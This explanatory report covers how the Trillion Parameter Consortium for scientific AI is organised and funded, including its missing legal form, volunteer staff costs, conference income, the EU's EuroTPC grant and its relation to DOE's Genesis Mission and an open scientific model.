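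Other members also host meetings, as BSC did for the 2024 European meeting. During TPC26, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) opened its building near Munich for a day to people who could not travel to Baltimore. According to MCML, the plan was for them to watch recordings of the opening sessions in the morning and a live stream in the afternoon, and for LRZ to transmit its own keynote to the American audience.

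There is no known company, foundation or association registered as TPC. The public announcements, conference pages and EU documents about TPC include no charter, memorandum of understanding between the founding organizations or central budget. Such papers may well exist, because three public institutions that run something together for three years would normally write down who does what, and they need not publish it.

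If TPC has no legal form, some other body has to sign its contracts, hold its money and answer for its debts. Tabor Communications announced a "partnership" with TPC to produce TPC25, which would ordinarily require a contract, but did not name the signatory. It is also unclear who owns TPC's name, website and Slack workspace. These questions are not urgent while the founders get on well, but they would matter if Argonne withdrew, because TPC would lose both its executive director and its event registration.

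### Staff time and computing time

Staff time is probably TPC's largest cost, although nobody has published a figure. If each of the 800 active participants gives TPC one working day a month, that adds up to 9,600 days a year, or more than 40 full-time employees. At a fairly low $150,000 per person per year, including overheads, employers would be contributing over $6 million a year. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but it would still be far more than any known grant to support TPC.

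The employers mostly get their money from governments. DOE funds Argonne and the other American national laboratories, and RIKEN depends mainly on the Japanese government. Relying on staff paid by their employers makes TPC cheap to run but also rather fragile, since a laboratory can move its researchers to other work without any formal decision about TPC.

Computing time costs more per project, and the machines' owners decide who gets it. The 2019 contract for Aurora was worth more than $500 million. If that sum is spread over five years, the seven-week training run implied by Foster's figures would cost about $13 million, and a run on the larger dataset that TPC's organizers hoped for would cost about $67 million, not counting electricity and staff.

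As at Argonne, researchers in Europe have to compete for computing time. They apply through the access calls of EuroHPC JU, whose supercomputers include JUPITER. TPC can help a team write a better proposal or find a partner with an allocation.

### Conference income

TPC, or someone acting for it, visibly collects money only for conferences. The TPC25 conference charged for registration, with an early-bird rate, and had sponsors, a tabletop exhibition and a job fair. Tabor was to "produce and promote" the event.

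At the HPC User Forum (2026), a supercomputing meeting in Austin, Texas, Mike Bernhardt had a five-minute slot to present TPC26 and its sponsorship options to potential participants. The agenda listed him as chief executive of a company called Team Libra. The presentation suggests that Team Libra helped promote TPC26, but does not establish whether the company produced the event or whether Tabor was still involved.

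There are no published accounts for either conference. The producer may have earned a fixed fee, or it may have taken the financial risk and kept any profit. If it kept the profit, a successful conference would bring TPC publicity and new members but no money. Even if TPC received a surplus, it would need someone to hold the money.

Some of the sponsorship comes from members. The Trillion Parameter Consortium listed Argonne, Oak Ridge, Berkeley Lab, RIKEN and the quantum computing company Quantinuum among the sponsors of TPC26. The site gives neither prices nor terms, so the three American laboratories may have contributed staff or services instead of cash. If they paid in cash, part of the conference's income was DOE money.

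### The European grant

The only known public grant specifically for work on TPC is European. At an informal meeting in January 2025, EuroHPC JU told its governing board about a planned call for proposals. The board approved the call on 13 February, and EuroHPC JU published it on 4 March as *International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a deadline of 4 June.

The call was for a Coordination and Support Action, a type of EU grant that pays for networking, meetings and planning. According to the text on CORDIS, applicants had to show a clear link with TPC. Their main tasks would be to establish EU-level representation in TPC's governance, help Europeans take part in its technical work, and write research roadmaps with recommendations for Europe. EuroHPC JU would fund only one proposal, covering 100% of the eligible costs, with a suggested contribution of up to €1.5 million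 over three years.

According to DevelopmentAid (2025), which republishes funding notices, the results the EU expected included a high-quality plan for developing very large AI models for science in Europe. The EU also expected its "vision, priorities and ethical standards" to be well reflected in TPC's discussions and governance. The tasks in the call did not include producing a trained model.

BSC led the winning proposal, EuroTPC. Its partners are the Finnish centre CSC, the Italian centre CINECA, the French firm Neovia Innovation and LRZ, which takes part through its parent, the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe’s Role in AI for Science* (2026) puts the EU contribution at €1,498,875, just under the suggested maximum of €1.5 million. The project runs from 1 May 2026 to 30 April 2029.

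That is about €500,000 a year, or €100,000 for each partner if they share it equally. That share might pay for one person at each partner, with a little left over for travel and events. By the estimate above, the whole three-year grant would buy at most about a week on Aurora.

CORDIS lists four work packages, the blocks into which EU projects divide their tasks and budgets:

- management of EuroTPC as a whole;
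- support for TPC's governance and research, and engagement with both;
- events, engagement and outreach;
- dissemination and impact.

None of them covers training a model or buying computing time. The grant goes to five European organizations for work in Europe, not into a central TPC budget, although TPC as a whole should benefit if that work brings in more people and better-prepared projects.

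The most tangible product will be a TPC Office in Europe, which EuroHPC JU wants to be the central hub for all TPC activity on the continent. That is ambitious for a budget of this size. Advisory boards will include experts from EuroHPC's supercomputing centres and from the EU's AI Factories, which give companies and researchers computing and technical help. EuroHPC JU oversaw 19 AI Factories in May 2026, so the boards could connect TPC with many organizations outside its membership.

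The partners will also write a roadmap for Europe with InPEx, an international initiative on the generation of supercomputers after exascale. The roadmap will set milestones and propose investments and policies. It may be the most influential part of the project, because the EU could use it to plan much larger grants.

### Whether Europe has gained a seat

CSC leads EuroTPC's work on governance. The job is difficult because EuroHPC JU can pay people to seek representation in TPC, but only TPC can grant it. TPC is not known to have announced the creation of a European seat, or even an observer's place, on its Executive Committee. Europe's known seat there is still the one BSC holds as a founding organization.

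CSC describes its task as coordinating EU-level representation "in the governance of the EuroTPC", so that TPC takes the EU's views into account. The call was for representation in the governance of TPC itself. The difference fits an arrangement in which Europeans agree on a position inside EuroTPC and BSC then takes it to the Executive Committee, though it may be only a slip.

This would be the simplest solution, since BSC coordinates EuroTPC and already sits on the committee. But BSC has its own interests as a research centre and an operator of large computers, and no published rule obliges it to put forward the other Europeans' views when it disagrees with them. A separate seat would avoid that problem but give Europe two places on a committee of four. Argonne and RIKEN might reasonably object, and Australia and Singapore could ask for seats on the same grounds.

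EuroTPC could have more success in the Planning and Strategy Team and the Technical Steering Group because a project with paid staff can send people who have time to attend meetings, while most of TPC's members rely on volunteers. A modest European grant could therefore give EuroTPC considerable practical influence without any formal change.

### DOE and the Genesis Mission

The United States supports TPC mainly through DOE's laboratories. EuroTPC has its own grant and work plan, but it has no known American counterpart. BigDATAwire reported that at TPC25, the DOE official Hal Finkel said his department wanted to help people find common interests and that such work "really is best when it is community-driven". He effectively endorsed TPC's approach but did not announce any money for the consortium.

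DOE's large commitment is to the Genesis Mission, a national AI-for-science programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, was the main keynote speaker at TPC26, and Stevens gave a keynote called "Agentic Science and the Genesis Mission".

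These speeches show close personal ties between the two efforts, but no formal link is known. DOE set up a separate body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, to bring in outside organizations. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) reported that in July 2026 it included 17 national laboratories, five nuclear-security plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organizations. Partners had committed more than $800 million in computing, cloud services, access to models, expertise and direct funding. TPC is not on the list of collaborators in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Consortium*.

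The two consortia share many members. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Quantinuum and SambaNova belong to TPC and are on DOE's list, and 14 of the 17 laboratories are TPC members. DOE's list also includes OpenAI and xAI, which are not TPC members. The Genesis consortium plans to use working groups to start partnerships, much as TPC does, and it has far more to offer a company that wants to work with the laboratories.

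The most likely effect of Genesis on TPC is competition for people. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* announced awards for a science cloud and a consortium to build AI models, both to support Genesis. In November 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil had disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. Whether or not he is right, laboratory researchers whose salaries come from Genesis projects will have to justify hours spent on TPC as useful to Genesis. They will often be able to, because the technical problems are much the same.

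### An open model without TPC

In July 2026 DOE began work on a model similar to the open model that TPC's leaders had proposed the previous September. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a partnership between DOE and Arcee, an American company that builds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Arcee will obtain the computing, train the model and release it. DOE's scientists will supply data, choose realistic research tasks, design tests and check the results.

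Neither the announcement nor DOE's own release of 7 August gives TPC a role, but Argonne hosts the website where organizations offer to contribute. Argonne, which does the most to host TPC, is therefore also helping with a national project that could meet part of the same need.

The DOE project has published several rules that TPC has not. Contributors must propose terms of use for their material. Reviewers then consider each offer in five steps: scientific fit, rights to the material, readiness of experts and tests, technical integration, and final selection (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Contributors will receive credit in the technical report. DOE could settle all this quickly because it is one government department working with one company. TPC would need agreement from institutions in several countries, and none of these institutions can give orders to the others.

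Members of a TPC working group could still submit a set of scientific tests through one of their employers, because the call for material is open to universities, laboratories, companies and non-profits. They would then be contributing to an American project under DOE's rules, with no say over its direction on TPC's behalf.

### National aims in an international consortium

EuroHPC JU's call linked representation in TPC to the "EU's sovereignty", and CORDIS lists "sovereign AI" as one of EuroTPC's aims. Sovereignty here means roughly that Europe can build and run important AI systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. American officials have similar ambitions. Gil described Genesis as an engine of innovation "that only America can deliver".

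EuroHPC JU, one of the European funders, argues that coordinated European work on open models will produce trustworthy AI for science and so strengthen Europe's digital autonomy. It also wants EuroTPC to learn from the strengths of TPC's other partners. DOE makes a similar case for open weights, which let a laboratory run a model on its own machines and keep the same version for years without relying on an outside supplier.

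This is convincing for anything that people can share without using it up. A good test of chemical reasoning is just as useful to a team in Chicago after a team in Barcelona has used it. The same is true of cleaned data, software and knowledge of how to train a model, and most of TPC's work so far has been of this kind. Open release also removes much of the worry about dependence on the United States, since a European centre that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if US policy changes.

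Machine time is different, because any week JUPITER spends training a joint model is unavailable to other European applicants. European partners would also depend on DOE until release if a joint model were trained on Aurora. If DOE decided partway through that it needed the machine for Genesis, they could lose months of work and would have no contract with TPC to fall back on. EuroTPC's roadmap is supposed to cover investment needs, so its writers will have to decide whether to recommend that Europe contribute computer time to a joint model or train its own.
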